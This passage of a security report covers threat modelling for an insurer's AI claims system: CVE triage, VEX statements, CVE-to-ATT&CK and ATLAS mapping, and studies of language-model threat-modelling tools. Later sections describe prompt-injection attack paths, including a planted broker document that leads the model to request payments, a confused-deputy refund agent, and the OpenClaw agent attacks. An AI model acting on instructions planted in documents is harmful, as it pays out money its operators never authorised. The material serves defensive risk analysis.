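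The researchers chose two programs on which Joern and a hand-made map of calls disagreed, so these error rates are not typical of Python, but they show how badly the check can fail. A cautious rule changed doubtful verdicts to "unknown" for 62 of the 113 functions in the first program, but for none of the five security findings that Joern had wrongly dismissed. The insurer's classifier also runs in Python, so a verdict of "unreachable" should lower an alert's priority rather than close its row.

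### Recording that a product is not affected

A supplier that has investigated an alert can publish the result in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement. This machine-readable record gives a product, a vulnerability and a status, such as "not affected", usually with a reason. Shi and colleagues use four kinds of reason: the flawed code is missing, the program cannot reach it, it needs a configuration that the product doesn't use, or the environment prevents the attack.

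Suppose a supplier sells the insurer a reporting tool that includes PyTorch 2.6.0 but never loads a checkpoint. The supplier could state that CVE-2026-24747 does not affect the tool because the tool cannot reach the flawed code. The insurer's scanner could then suppress the alert for that tool but keep it for the classifier. If a later version of the tool lets users import models, the statement no longer applies, so the register should cite the tool version that the statement covers.

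Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX is only a format for communicating a conclusion. Someone still has to do the analysis, usually the supplier, who has an interest in the answer. At a meeting on government supply chains, reported in *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025), participants worried that large companies benefit from declaring their own products unaffected. Several wanted more openness about statements that had proved wrong.

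Language-model agents can do some of the analysis. In *VEX-Bench*, an agent read the project's code and searched the web for information about the CVE. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate at 89.3%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 88.4%. A program that always answered "not affected" would score 70.7%.

Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes each model made. GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms but missed about six of the 22 affected projects in an average run, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed fewer than three. A security team might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 despite its lower accuracy. Both models were less accurate when giving the reason for a verdict, at 78.2% and 76.4%, although some reasons marked wrong were also valid. The agents are much better than the scanners, but an analyst should still check a "not affected" verdict before closing a row in the register.

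### How one weakness leads to dozens of techniques

Once a scanner has found a CVE, a program can follow the remaining links without looking at the insurer's system. In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tested one such program, CVE2CAPEC, for CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The open-source tool follows the chain from CWE through CAPEC to ATT&CK, and they examined its output for 39,156 CVEs from 2024.

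The tool assigned at least one technique to 88.3% of the CVEs. Labelled CVEs had a median of 8 techniques and a mean of 13.3, and 7,381 had 20 or more. The tool assigned the most common technique, Path Interception by PATH Environment Variable, to 53% of the labelled CVEs, or about 18,300. In this attack, someone puts a malicious program in a folder that the operating system searches before the one containing the genuine program. This technique cannot plausibly apply to half of all vulnerabilities.

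CVE-2024-21732, a cross-site scripting flaw, shows how such labels arise. This type of flaw lets an attacker insert a script into a web page and have it run in another visitor's browser. The tool followed the flaw's class, CWE-79, through 48 attack patterns to techniques that included path interception and file obfuscation. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found no connection between these techniques and cross-site scripting.

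Each link may be reasonable on its own, but following them in sequence can connect a flaw to techniques that may not apply to it. A pattern can belong under a weakness if it exploits some flaws of that class, and a technique can belong under a pattern if attackers use it in some versions of the attack. The tool keeps every pattern and technique, so the list can grow at both steps.

The labels also depend on the class rather than on the CVE, so two flaws with the same CWE number get the same techniques, even if one is in a public web server and the other is in a program that loads checkpoints on an isolated machine. Stricter rules can shorten the list. *A Systematic Approach to Predict the Impact of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Using LLMs* (Høst, Lison and Moonen, 2025) cites a case in which BRON, a database that joins the same catalogues, produced 84 techniques and a stricter method produced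 2.

These errors compound when a team runs the whole chain. Suppose a scanner produces 100 alerts, of which 27 concern projects that are affected, and the chain assigns eight techniques to each alert's CVE. The team then has 800 labels, of which 584 belong to false alarms, and the other 216 may include techniques that don't fit.

### Learning from experts' mappings

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy skipped CWE and CAPEC and predicted techniques directly from the CVE's description. They trained a classifier on 1,207 CVEs that MITRE's analysts had mapped to ATT&CK by hand. For each CVE, the analysts recorded how an attacker exploits the flaw (the exploitation technique), what the attacker gains immediately (the primary impact) and what that makes possible (the secondary impact).

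The classifier is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model small enough to run on an ordinary processor. It was trained on 1,086 CVEs and tested on the other 121. For comparison, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used a text-similarity method that needs no training. It converts the descriptions of the CVE and of each technique into lists of numbers and ranks the techniques by how close their numbers are to the CVE's.

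| Measure | Meaning | Text similarity | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in the top 3 | Share of the experts' techniques among the first three suggestions | 0.257 | 0.482 |
| Recall in the top 5 | The same for the first five | 0.322 | 0.686 |
| Recall in the top 10 | The same for the first ten | 0.491 | 0.842 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the position of the first correct suggestion, averaged over the CVEs | 0.397 | 0.620 |

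The classifier's figures come from one run with a flawed testing procedure. After correcting the procedure, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy obtained an average top-five recall of 0.673 over five runs, still about twice the 0.322 for text similarity.

The recall of 0.673 measures how many of the experts' techniques the classifier suggests, not how many of its suggestions are right. For CVE-2021-44077, a flaw in IT support software, two of the classifier's first five suggestions matched the experts' techniques. The experts had listed 12 techniques, but only six were among the 57 that the classifier can suggest. Its recall for this CVE was therefore two out of six, or 0.33, and would have been 0.17 if all 12 had counted.

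The 57 techniques are about a quarter of ATT&CK's top-level techniques. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy merged sub-techniques into their parents and left out techniques with fewer than five training examples. A missing suggestion isn't evidence that a technique doesn't apply, since the classifier may be unable to suggest it.

Even among the 57 techniques, the classifier does badly on rare ones. Its micro-F1 was 0.410, but its macro-F1 was only 0.177. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted techniques that are correct) and recall (the share of correct techniques that were predicted) in a score from 0 to 1. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common techniques dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each technique, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one. A model that scored 0.9 on five common techniques and zero on the other 52 would have a macro-F1 of 0.08.

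### Why two experiments gave the wrong answer

More training data might help with rare techniques, but expert labels are expensive. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore asked a language model, Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, to label more CVEs. They first compared its labels with the experts' on the 121 test CVEs and found a micro-F1 of about 0.39, slightly below the classifier's 0.407.

They then added the new labels to the training data and measured recall in the top five.

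| Experiment | Expert labels only | With language-model labels | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, 297 CVEs added | 0.683 | 0.633 | Harm |
| Five runs, 297 added | 0.641 | 0.670 | Benefit |
| Five new runs, 297 added | 0.682 | 0.670 | No benefit |
| Corrected procedure, 297 added | 0.673 | 0.655 | No benefit |
| Corrected procedure, 984 added | 0.673 | 0.651 | No benefit, and worse results on rare techniques |

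The apparent benefit of extra labels in the second experiment came from an unusually low score for the model trained only on expert labels. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy repeated the runs, that model's score rose from 0.641 to 0.682, while the model with extra labels scored 0.670 again.

The scores moved so much because of how the researchers chose the final model. They saved a version after each of 40 passes through the training data, picked the one with the best macro-F1 on the test set, and reported its results on that same test set. With only 119 usable test examples, some versions scored better by luck, and this procedure tended to pick them. Tiny differences in the order of a graphics processor's calculations could also change which version was picked. Three runs with identical settings scored 0.636, 0.683 and 0.685.

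Repeating each experiment five times was therefore not enough. The corrected procedure sets aside part of the training data to choose a version and uses the test set once, at the end. Under this procedure, adding 984 language-model labels lowered macro-F1 from 0.177 to 0.151.

More expert labels did improve recall in the top five, from 0.556 with 243 labelled CVEs to 0.673 with 972, and recall was still rising slowly at that point. The experiment therefore suggests that label quality limits this classifier more than the number of labels. It doesn't rule out language models as labellers, because it tested only one local model family, and a stronger model or human review might raise the agreement.

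### TRIAGE and SMET

Høst and colleagues' system, TRIAGE, uses a language model to make the predictions directly, combining two methods. In one, the model answers questions based on MITRE's written rules for mapping CVEs. In the other, it receives about 235 examples that experts have mapped and ranks techniques for a new CVE.

TRIAGE was tested with GPT-4o-mini on part of a set of 296 CVEs that attackers had exploited, and compared with SMET. SMET is an earlier system that extracts phrases about the attack from a CVE's description and matches them with descriptions of techniques. It doesn't need CVEs already mapped to techniques for training. Recall in the top five was 0.62 for TRIAGE and 0.24 for SMET. Without secondary impacts, it was 0.70 for TRIAGE and 0.28 for SMET.

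TRIAGE's 0.62 and the CIRCL classifier's 0.673 aren't comparable because the studies used different test CVEs. TRIAGE also chooses from all of ATT&CK's techniques for company networks, while the CIRCL classifier chooses from only 57.

Both studies suggest that expert examples help. In a test on 100 CVEs with a shortened prompt, removing the examples cut TRIAGE's top-five recall for exploitation techniques from 0.67 to 0.34. TRIAGE was also much better at predicting how an attack begins than what follows. In the main test, its top-five recall was 0.73 for exploitation techniques, 0.52 for primary impacts and 0.20 for secondary impacts. A short CVE description often contains little about what an attacker does after getting in.

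Some of TRIAGE's apparent mistakes may be omissions by the experts. The description of CVE-2021-21975 mentions a type of flaw for which MITRE's rules give likely impacts, but the experts recorded none. TRIAGE suggested plausible ones, which the test counted as wrong. These recall figures measure agreement with one particular group of experts.

### What carries over to ATLAS

Both studies map CVEs to ATT&CK, so their error rates don't directly measure how well software can map CVEs to ATLAS. Mapping to ATLAS would probably have the same problem with broad classes, because a chain that goes through CWE-502 gives every flaw in that class the same labels, whichever catalogue it ends in. A program could also map ATT&CK techniques to ATLAS using the references in ATLAS, but some of those references are missing or out of date.

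A classifier for ATLAS would need its own expert examples, and CVEs could supply only some of them. Under CIRCL's minimum, each of the 101 top-level techniques in the May 2026 release of ATLAS would need at least five, though one CVE can count towards several techniques. Flaws such as those in PyTorch could provide examples of unsafe files, but no CVE describes an attacker reading a research paper or sending thousands of ordinary queries to copy a model. Examples of those techniques would have to come from incident reports or research, and a system that works well on short CVE descriptions might do worse on such texts.

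### Components without a CVE

Software cannot link most machine learning components to known vulnerabilities or attack techniques, because these components have no matching vulnerability record. A scanner needs that record to report anything, even when the component's AIBOM entry is complete.

Only the insurer has its fine-tuned classifier, so outside researchers are unlikely to file a vulnerability record for it. Evasion and poisoning also don't require a mistake in the code, so the search returns nothing whether the model is sound or poisoned.

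Of the eight finished rows in the insurer's register, only row 1, which covers the malicious file that PyTorch loads, starts from a known CVE. A fully automated chain would have missed at least the poisoned training data, the altered photographs, the planted instructions and the payment tool's excessive powers. To find these, the team still needs to look up threats by component type or analyze what an attacker could do. The register should also distinguish "no CVE found" from "no threat found", because readers could easily confuse the two.

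### The case for suggestions

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy argue for using their classifier to suggest techniques that an analyst then confirms. CIRCL already does this on its public vulnerability website, where each page shows ranked techniques with a warning that nobody has verified them. There are now hundreds of thousands of CVEs, too many to process entirely by hand. A small model that runs locally also lets a team analyse an undisclosed flaw without sending the details to an outside company.

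Suggestions save work even when many are wrong, because an analyst can reject three bad techniques out of five much faster than they can read more than 200. TRIAGE costs about $0.07 and takes 50 seconds per CVE, so the analyst's time will usually cost more than the software.

The main objection is that analysts may trust the list too much and stop after seeing five plausible techniques, although on average the classifier's first five omit about a third of the experts' techniques. To limit this, the analyst can write down how the attack would work before opening the suggestions, then use the list to look for omissions.

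Automation is safer for adding candidates to the register than for removing them. A wrong suggestion wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a wrong "unreachable" or "not affected" label could leave a real flaw open for years. The insurer could have a scanner create a draft row for each match and require a named person to record a reason before closing it.

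## How well do language models produce threat models?

Only one of the insurer's eight finished rows started from a CVE, so a scanner could not have drafted the other seven. Several research teams have tested whether a language model can find threats from a description of the whole system.

### The usual procedure

Most of these tools follow roughly the same steps:

1. Someone gives the model a description of the system, such as a data flow diagram with notes, or its source code.
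2. A program retrieves relevant entries from taxonomies such as ATLAS and adds them to the prompt.
3. The model writes a list of threats.
4. The model, or a separate program, attaches a technique identifier to each threat.
5. A program, another model or a person checks the result.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tests ThreMoLIA, a tool that works much like this. ThreMoLIA's taxonomies include STRIDE, ATLAS and OWASP's lists for machine learning and language models, and it can also draw on a team's earlier threat models.

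### How ThreatForest works

In *THREATFOREST*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) present a more elaborate system that they built at Amazon Web Services for cloud applications. It reads an application's code and produces attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into smaller goals and concrete steps. In the tests, ThreatForest ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025.

ThreatForest divides the work among several agents, each with its own instructions:

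- The scanner lists the application's services, login methods and data flows.
- The interviewer asks the user about things the code may not show, starting with the stage of deployment.
- The threat agent writes threats in a fixed form, which names the attacker, their access, what they do and the harm that follows.
- The tree agent breaks one threat down into steps, and several copies of it work in parallel.
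- The mitigation agent proposes countermeasures.

A smaller model, ATTACK-BERT, uses text similarity to match each attack step to the closest ATT&CK technique. CIRCL's classifier outperformed text similarity on CVEs.

Ordinary programs check the output along the way. For example, they reject a threat that refers to a component the scanner did not find, and send the work back to the agent. But they cannot recognise a well-formed threat that is wrong. At three points, a person can also correct the work before it goes further.

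Leo and colleagues ran ThreatForest on seven sample applications: car manufacturing, identity federation, a chatbot, healthcare analytics, access management, meeting transcription and travel booking. For comparison, they had the same model do the whole job in a single call. The first four rows give scores from 0 to 1. The technique mapping score is the share of mappings judged defensible. For the other three, 0.5 means "acceptable" and 0.75 means "good".

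| Measure | ThreatForest | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Technique mapping | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Different techniques per application | 89 | About 29 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

One threat to the chatbot shows how the mapping goes wrong. An insider with database access copies personal data from stored conversations. ATTACK-BERT mapped the insider's existing permission to Serverless Execution, although having a permission is not an attack technique. It mapped the search through the conversations to Chat Messages, which the evaluation accepted. That was generous, because ATT&CK lists Chat Messages under Unsecured Credentials as a technique for finding passwords, and this insider is looking for personal data.

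Leo and colleagues conclude that ATTACK-BERT is the bottleneck, since Claude did much better when it chose techniques from memory. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because Claude mapped its own 87 steps in the single call, and these may have been easier to map than ThreatForest's 240.

The extra steps also add few useful mappings. ThreatForest produced about 65 acceptable mappings and 175 unacceptable ones per application. If the single call mapped all its steps, it produced about 55 acceptable mappings and 32 unacceptable ones. An analyst using ThreatForest would gain about ten acceptable mappings but have to reject over 140 more unacceptable ones.

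The score for mitigations is puzzling because ThreatForest writes mitigations for the techniques it has mapped, and most of those mappings were wrong. The mitigation agent may have relied mainly on the attack tree and the application description, or advice may have scored well in the evaluation merely because it sounded specific.

### What a panel of language models can establish

Language models gave all these scores. Three raters judged each item. One was told to be critical, one to penalise anything that did not fit the application's technology, and one to look for omissions and inventions. A fourth model then reviewed their scores and could lower but not raise them. Leo and colleagues plan to have human experts review the results, but the published scores do not depend on that review.

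The raters agreed on 90% of the mappings. To check that the scores did not depend on one family of models, Leo and colleagues had a model from another family score 56 items without seeing the panel's scores. On the five-level scale, it came within one level of the panel 97.6% of the time but matched the panel exactly only about half the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient test, because one level is the difference between "acceptable" and "good". The sample included only 14 mappings, and the model agreed with the panel on 12 of them.

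This evidence shows that the panel applies its standards fairly consistently, so it is useful for comparing two versions of a tool. It can also find faults visible in the text, such as a threat to a database that the application does not have. The low mapping score therefore probably reflects a real weakness.

The panel cannot establish that a threat exists in the application. The raters worked from the scanner's description, so if the scanner missed a database, they could not detect the omission. They also had no list of the application's actual flaws, so their completeness scores reflect only what a language model would predict. A second family of models does not solve either problem, and it may make some of the same mistakes as the first.

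### Testing against known vulnerabilities

Adamov and colleagues avoid these problems by using two deliberately vulnerable applications built for training and practice. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has 7 known vulnerabilities in the test, and VulnBank, a banking application, has 63. The researchers gave ThreMoLIA and Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool the same diagrams and descriptions but not the lists of vulnerabilities. An expert counted a vulnerability as found if at least one threat described it or the condition that makes it exploitable.

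ThreMoLIA used GPT-5, a model from August 2025. For VulnBank, Adamov and colleagues also tried adding project documentation.

| Application | Tool and input | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, no extra documentation | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, first addition | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, second addition | 52 of 63 (83%) |
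| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, both results combined | 58 of 63 (92%) |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 (56%) |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all ten. Of the other 53 flaws, ThreMoLIA found 48 at best and Microsoft's tool found 35, so the language model's advantage extended beyond threats against AI.

Planted vulnerabilities provide a firmer test than comparison with one expert's threat model, because they are known to be present and a tool that doesn't find one has missed a real problem. An expert may overlook a threat or describe it more broadly than the tool does, and a tool gets no credit for finding something the expert missed. The list of experts' threats used to test ThreatFinderAI had this weakness. With planted vulnerabilities, someone still has to judge whether a threat matches a vulnerability,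 but this is a narrower question than whether a threat model is good.

However, the test measures only what a tool finds, not how much irrelevant material it produces. A tool that listed a thousand threats would score higher than one that listed thirty if it found one more flaw. Adamov and colleagues correctly argue that a threat without a matching vulnerability may still be valid, since there is no upper limit on valid threats, but an analyst still has to read every threat the tool lists.

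GPT-5 may also have seen both applications during training, because their code is public. Adamov and colleagues changed the names to reduce this risk, but the model might still have recognised the designs. Practice applications tend to contain well-known flaws, so a standard checklist for web applications might have found many of them without using the diagrams. Testing such a checklist alongside the tools would show how much the model got from the diagrams. Finally, Adamov and colleagues developed ThreMoLIA themselves, and two applications are a small sample.

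### Small models and STRIDE categories

Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, set a much narrower task. They gave models descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied, to test whether extra training on telecommunications or cybersecurity texts helped.

They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all Llama models from 2024 or adapted versions of these. The models were much smaller and mostly older than those in the other two studies. They combined the models with different prompts and ways of generating answers, which gave 52 configurations. The main score was F1, reduced in proportion to the share of unusable answers.

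The best score was 68.75%, from a general-purpose model, and the extra training brought no consistent improvement. The six threats and six categories make 36 yes-or-no decisions, 14 of which should be yes. Choosing every category for every threat would score 56%, so even the best score is less impressive than it looks. Only 8 of the 52 configurations beat 56%.

With so few threats, small differences between models mean little. The best model adapted to cybersecurity scored 64.71%, and it trailed only because it gave two more wrong categories.

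In half the configurations, the models chose their words partly at random, so Pourhanifeh and colleagues ran each threat ten times and kept the categories that appeared in at least five runs. The smaller models often changed their answers from run to run. In one configuration, a 1-billion-parameter model gave unusable answers 70% of the time, compared with 17% when it always chose the most likely next word.

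The unusable answers were of several kinds:

- blank answers, stray symbols or program code without a category;
- labels that are not STRIDE categories, such as the name of a network interface;
- two conflicting classifications of the same threat;
- an explanation that contradicted the label, for example one that described spoofing but chose tampering.

One answer cited a telecommunications standard that the researchers could not find. An analyst might easily trust such an answer because it appears to have an official source.

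No model answered that it could not decide, although this would sometimes have been reasonable. For example, the description of a man-in-the-middle attack includes only where the attack can happen and that it requires inadequate security. It does not mention whether the attacker reads, changes or blocks the traffic. A better model might guess the expected categories, but they do not follow from the description.

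### Has a language model found threats that ATLAS lacks?

A language model can also search the research literature for threats that the taxonomies have missed. In a December 2025 study, Foundjem and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, to do this. Their search returned 4,820 articles, and GPT-4o extracted 55 attack methods from a random sample of 300. They added 26 cases from ATLAS and 12 from the AI Incident Database, for a total of 93 threats.

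This total combines methods with individual incidents, so it is not a count of 93 kinds of attack. A random sample is also a poor way to look for rare threats. If only one of the 4,820 articles described a particular attack, the sample had about a 6% chance of including it.

The study also covers software repositories. There were 854 according to the abstract, but the researchers report keeping 834 projects from GitHub and 11 from a database of Python advisories, so the total was probably 845. The researchers searched the GitHub projects' issue trackers for security terms and found valid CVE numbers in 86 repositories. The dependencies with the most severe vulnerabilities included the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and the text editor Vim, none of which is specific to machine learning.

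Foundjem and colleagues claim to have found several threats missing from ATLAS. The abstract names three:

- **Stealing models through commercial APIs.** The 26 ATLAS cases in the study already include an attack on Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran, in which researchers copied the translation models by querying them.
- **Leaking training data that a model has memorised.** The paper's own table gives this threat an ATLAS identifier, as it does for model stealing.
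- **Using a model's own preferences to improve an attack.** The attacker asks the model to compare attempts and builds on the better one. This arguably falls under LLM Prompt Injection in the July 2026 release of ATLAS when the aim is a jailbreak. Whether it counts as missing depends on whether ATLAS should list each way of finding such a prompt.

The identifiers in that table are also doubtful, because they look like "EXF-T1041", whereas ATLAS identifiers begin with "AML.T". Either the table is wrong to place the two threats in ATLAS, or the claim that they are missing from ATLAS is wrong.

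The 12 incidents cannot be used to identify missing techniques either, because the researchers kept only incidents whose methods matched ATLAS or ATT&CK. At most, the incidents were missing from ATLAS's case studies. One of them is the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, and the study names no machine learning model in that case.

ATLAS has also grown since the researchers collected their data. Their copy had 52 techniques, about half as many as the May 2026 release. Another threat they describe, abuse of the functions an agent may call, fits the technique now called AI Agent Tool Invocation. The study is therefore weak evidence of gaps in ATLAS today. A team that wants to add one of the study's threats to a register should first search the current release.

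### Which faults could better models remove?

All these studies used models that are now more than a year old, and stronger ones have since appeared, so the reported error rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would err. Some of the faults are more likely to disappear than others.

| Fault | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|
| Blank, malformed or contradictory answers | Very probably. The models with 8 billion parameters gave no unusable answers when prompted in their standard chat format |
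| Invented technique identifiers | Yes, but a program can already catch them by looking up each identifier in the taxonomy's data file |
| Wrong techniques | Probably. Claude's own choices were judged defensible about twice as often as ATTACK-BERT's |
| Threats that depend on facts missing from the description | Only by asking for those facts |

The lookup should not be left to the model, because models can invent identifiers. In one of Foundjem and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o's reasoning states that "IMP-T1645" exists in ATLAS, although it does not have the form of an ATLAS identifier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented no ATT&CK identifiers in the single-call test, but a separate lookup is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and works with any model.

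Missing facts are a harder problem. The insurer's code and diagrams may not show whether anyone checks the documents that brokers send, which affects how likely a planted instruction is. They also may not show whether handlers look at the photographs before accepting the classifier's result, which affects how much damage a backdoor could do. A stronger model can write a more convincing threat description without either fact, which could make the omission harder to notice.

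In the VulnBank test, the same model found 46 vulnerabilities before the first addition of documentation and 54 after it. The second addition brought no further gain, so the choice of documents probably matters more than their length.

The insurer could therefore ask the model to list the facts each threat depends on, say where it found them, and write "unknown" for any it couldn't find. The insurer could then use ThreatForest's interviewer to ask the claims department, which knows how handlers work, about the unknowns. The row stays open until someone answers, as with any other unknown.

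## Which threats does a component-by-component register miss?

Row 7 of the insurer's register concerns a false broker who submits a policy document with an instruction to pay a claim. The attack needs three components: the document store, the language model and the payment tool.

Each part works as designed. The document store returns a relevant passage, the model acts on the text in its input, and the tool carries out a valid request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent requests a refund because of an instruction in an attachment. The agent is a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. A second agent then grants the refund because the first one asked, so it is a confused deputy too.

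Row 7 alone does not show how dangerous the planted document is, because the relevant facts are spread over three rows.

| Fact | Where the register records it |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks new documents | Row 7, policy documents |
| The model turned 4 of 200 test forms into payment requests | Row 3, language model |
| The tool's permissions let the model pay | Row 6, payment tool |

This becomes a problem if, for example, the insurer raises the limit on payments that the model can request. Row 6 reopens because its review trigger includes the tool's limits. Row 7 stays closed, even though its cost estimate of $250,000 may now be far too low, because only changed test results or a new source of documents trigger its review.

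### A row for a connection

One remedy is to add rows for what passes between two components. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyses a robot that gets its plans from a hosted language model. It applies STRIDE to interactions instead of single elements, and concentrates on data flows that cross a trust boundary, where data enters or leaves a protected part of the system. Its diagram has 26 data flows, 14 of which cross a boundary, at six points.

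Quite different attacks can use the wireless link between the robot and its server. An attacker might intercept commands or falsify sensor readings there, and written instructions that the robot's camera picks up from its surroundings also travel over this link. A list organised by component would probably put these attacks under the network, the sensors and the language model, so an analyst might not notice that they share a route.

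Some providers let a hosted model call tools on the provider's side, so outside content can also reach the model without passing through the owner's server and without the owner seeing it. If the insurer's provider offered web search this way, the insurer's register would need a row for that connection even though the insurer never handles the data.

A row for the connection between the policy documents and the language model could look like this.

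| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What passes | Passages that the search program selects |
| Who can influence it | Any broker, and anyone who poses as one |
| What it can affect | The model's answers and its requests to the payment tool |
| Check at the crossing | None |
| Threat | A passage contains an instruction (AML.T0051) |
| Review trigger | A new source of documents; new search settings; any change to the model's tools or their limits |

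With this trigger, the row would reopen when the insurer raises the payment limit.

Existing tools give little help in finding connections between components. *AgentFlow* (2026), which presents a competing tool, compares two programs that generate AI inventories. Trusera's program listed 3,615 components and no relationships between them. Cisco's listed 141 components and 22 relationships, mostly between agents and the models they use. An insurer would probably have to add the link from the model to the payment tool by hand.

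### A row for an attack path

A connection row covers one step, but the insurer loses money only after several. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, therefore model whole attack paths, using a healthcare assistant as their example. They start from an attacker's goal, such as leaking patient records, and work backwards. Each path has three parts:

- **Preconditions** are what the attacker must achieve before the attack is possible.
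- **Execution** is the attack itself.
- **Final impact** is the harm to the organisation if the attack succeeds.

The resulting tree shows which steps are alternatives, which must all happen, and which must happen in order. The analyst attaches each control to the step it makes harder and sets the impact once, for the goal of the whole path. Setting the impact this way suits the planted document, because the insurer loses no money until the tool sends it.

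For the claims system, the path might look like this before treatment. The percentages are invented, and each assumes the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Part | Chance per year | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false broker gets a document into the store | Precondition | 30% | Verify brokers |
| The search program gives the passage to the model | Precondition | 50% | Leave out unverified documents |
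| The model requests a payment | Execution | 20% | Tell the model to ignore commands in documents |
| The tool sends the money | Execution | 100% | Have a handler release every payment |
| The insurer loses $250,000 | Impact | – | Limit the size of payments |

The chance of the whole path is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3%, and the expected loss is $7,500, as in row 7. Listing the steps separately also lets a reader recalculate the loss when one of them changes. If new search settings raised the second probability from 50% to 80%, the expected loss would rise to $12,000.

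The figures are still guesses, and they may depend on one another. An attacker skilled enough to get a passage selected can probably also write a persuasive instruction, so the 20% has to be an estimate for that attacker, not an average one. Nagaraja and Bahsi use CVSS exploitability values instead of probabilities. Where a step has no CVE, they have to assume the values, so their scores are more useful for comparing paths than for estimating losses.

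Attack paths also show which controls block the most attacks. In the healthcare example, ordinary intrusions, attacks on the model and manipulated prompts often merged into a few main paths with shared choke points. At the insurer, the paths from a claim form and from a policy document meet at the request to the payment tool. Verifying brokers blocks only the policy document path, while having a handler release payments can stop both.

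The category column cannot replace this analysis. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent systems, points out that risk labels identify consequences rather than causes and that the same risk can arise through several paths, so two rows labelled "unauthorised payment" may need different controls.

Recording paths between components makes the register longer. Six components give 30 ordered pairs and 120 ordered sequences of three, and longer paths add more. A team can keep the register manageable by recording only paths that follow real connections, start somewhere an outsider can reach, and end at something worth protecting.

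### What the OpenClaw attacks had in common

OpenClaw is an autonomous agent that can read web pages and messages, remember what it has read, and run commands on its user's computer. MITRE (2026) mapped reported attacks on it to ATLAS and combined them into a graph of attack paths. The February report summarises four cases, which began with control panels exposed to the internet, a malicious add-on, a malicious link, and a web page with hidden instructions.

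The paths had several techniques in common, most often direct and indirect prompt injection, calls to the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such shared steps "chokepoint techniques".

Many of the weaknesses come from how OpenClaw's parts combine. The same agent reads untrusted content and performs powerful actions, using one memory for both. That memory stores text from websites in the same way as the user's commands, with no record of which to trust. In a component-level register, the memory might look fairly harmless unless the analyst knew which tools act on its contents. MITRE gives a CVE number for only one of the four cases, the malicious link, so a vulnerability scan could easily have missed the others.

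One control MITRE recommends is restricting the agent's tools while it works with untrusted data. This control applies to the connection between the data and the tool, because neither is a problem alone. A strict version would be impractical for the insurer, since the model has to read policy documents to handle almost any claim. Having a handler release each payment achieves much the same result without stopping the work.

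MITRE suggests prioritizing the most frequent techniques and using a technique's maturity as a proxy for its likelihood. The evidence for this is weak, because security researchers discovered or demonstrated all four attacks within ten days and against one product, so the graph partly reflects what they chose to try. The case for defending shared steps is stronger, because a control there can block several paths even if nobody knows which one an attacker will choose.

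### Three pilots at Johns Hopkins

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes Smurf, the first pilot by a team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Smurf produced an AI bill of materials, an inventory with ten categories of information, from training data and hardware to ethics. The team found that a complete entry did not mean that anyone understood the model's security, that many entries relied on publishers' claims that nobody could verify, and that filling in the fields by hand took too much work at scale.

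In the second pilot, the team tried the AIBOM on OPAL, the laboratory's internal platform for language models, and also completed one for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions asked for information that the publisher had never released. The team drew five lessons:

1. Ask for information that someone can verify, and accept "undisclosed by publisher" as an answer.
2. Tie each question to a threat. A question about the origin of a dataset, for example, should help to find poisoned data.
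3. Give developers and deployers separate questions, because deployers cannot answer for the training.
4. Ask for files that a program can read instead of free text.
5. Explain why each question matters, what a good answer looks like and what the reviewer should do with it.

The team's main conclusion was that an inventory records a system's parts but not how they combine to make it vulnerable.

The third pilot replaced much of the form-filling with tests. Its framework, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), has 41 fields and starts from ATLAS threats that someone can check by examining or running a model.

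| Category | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and release integrity | 10 | A hash of each file |
| Packaging and serialisation safety | 10 | Which files the loader refused, and why |
| Structure and adapters | 8 | The base model |
| Runtime probes | 8 | Results of a search for backdoors |
| Evaluation and disclosure | 5 | Benchmark results |

All eight mandatory fields are in the first two categories, so a model could meet the minimum without anyone having tested its behaviour.

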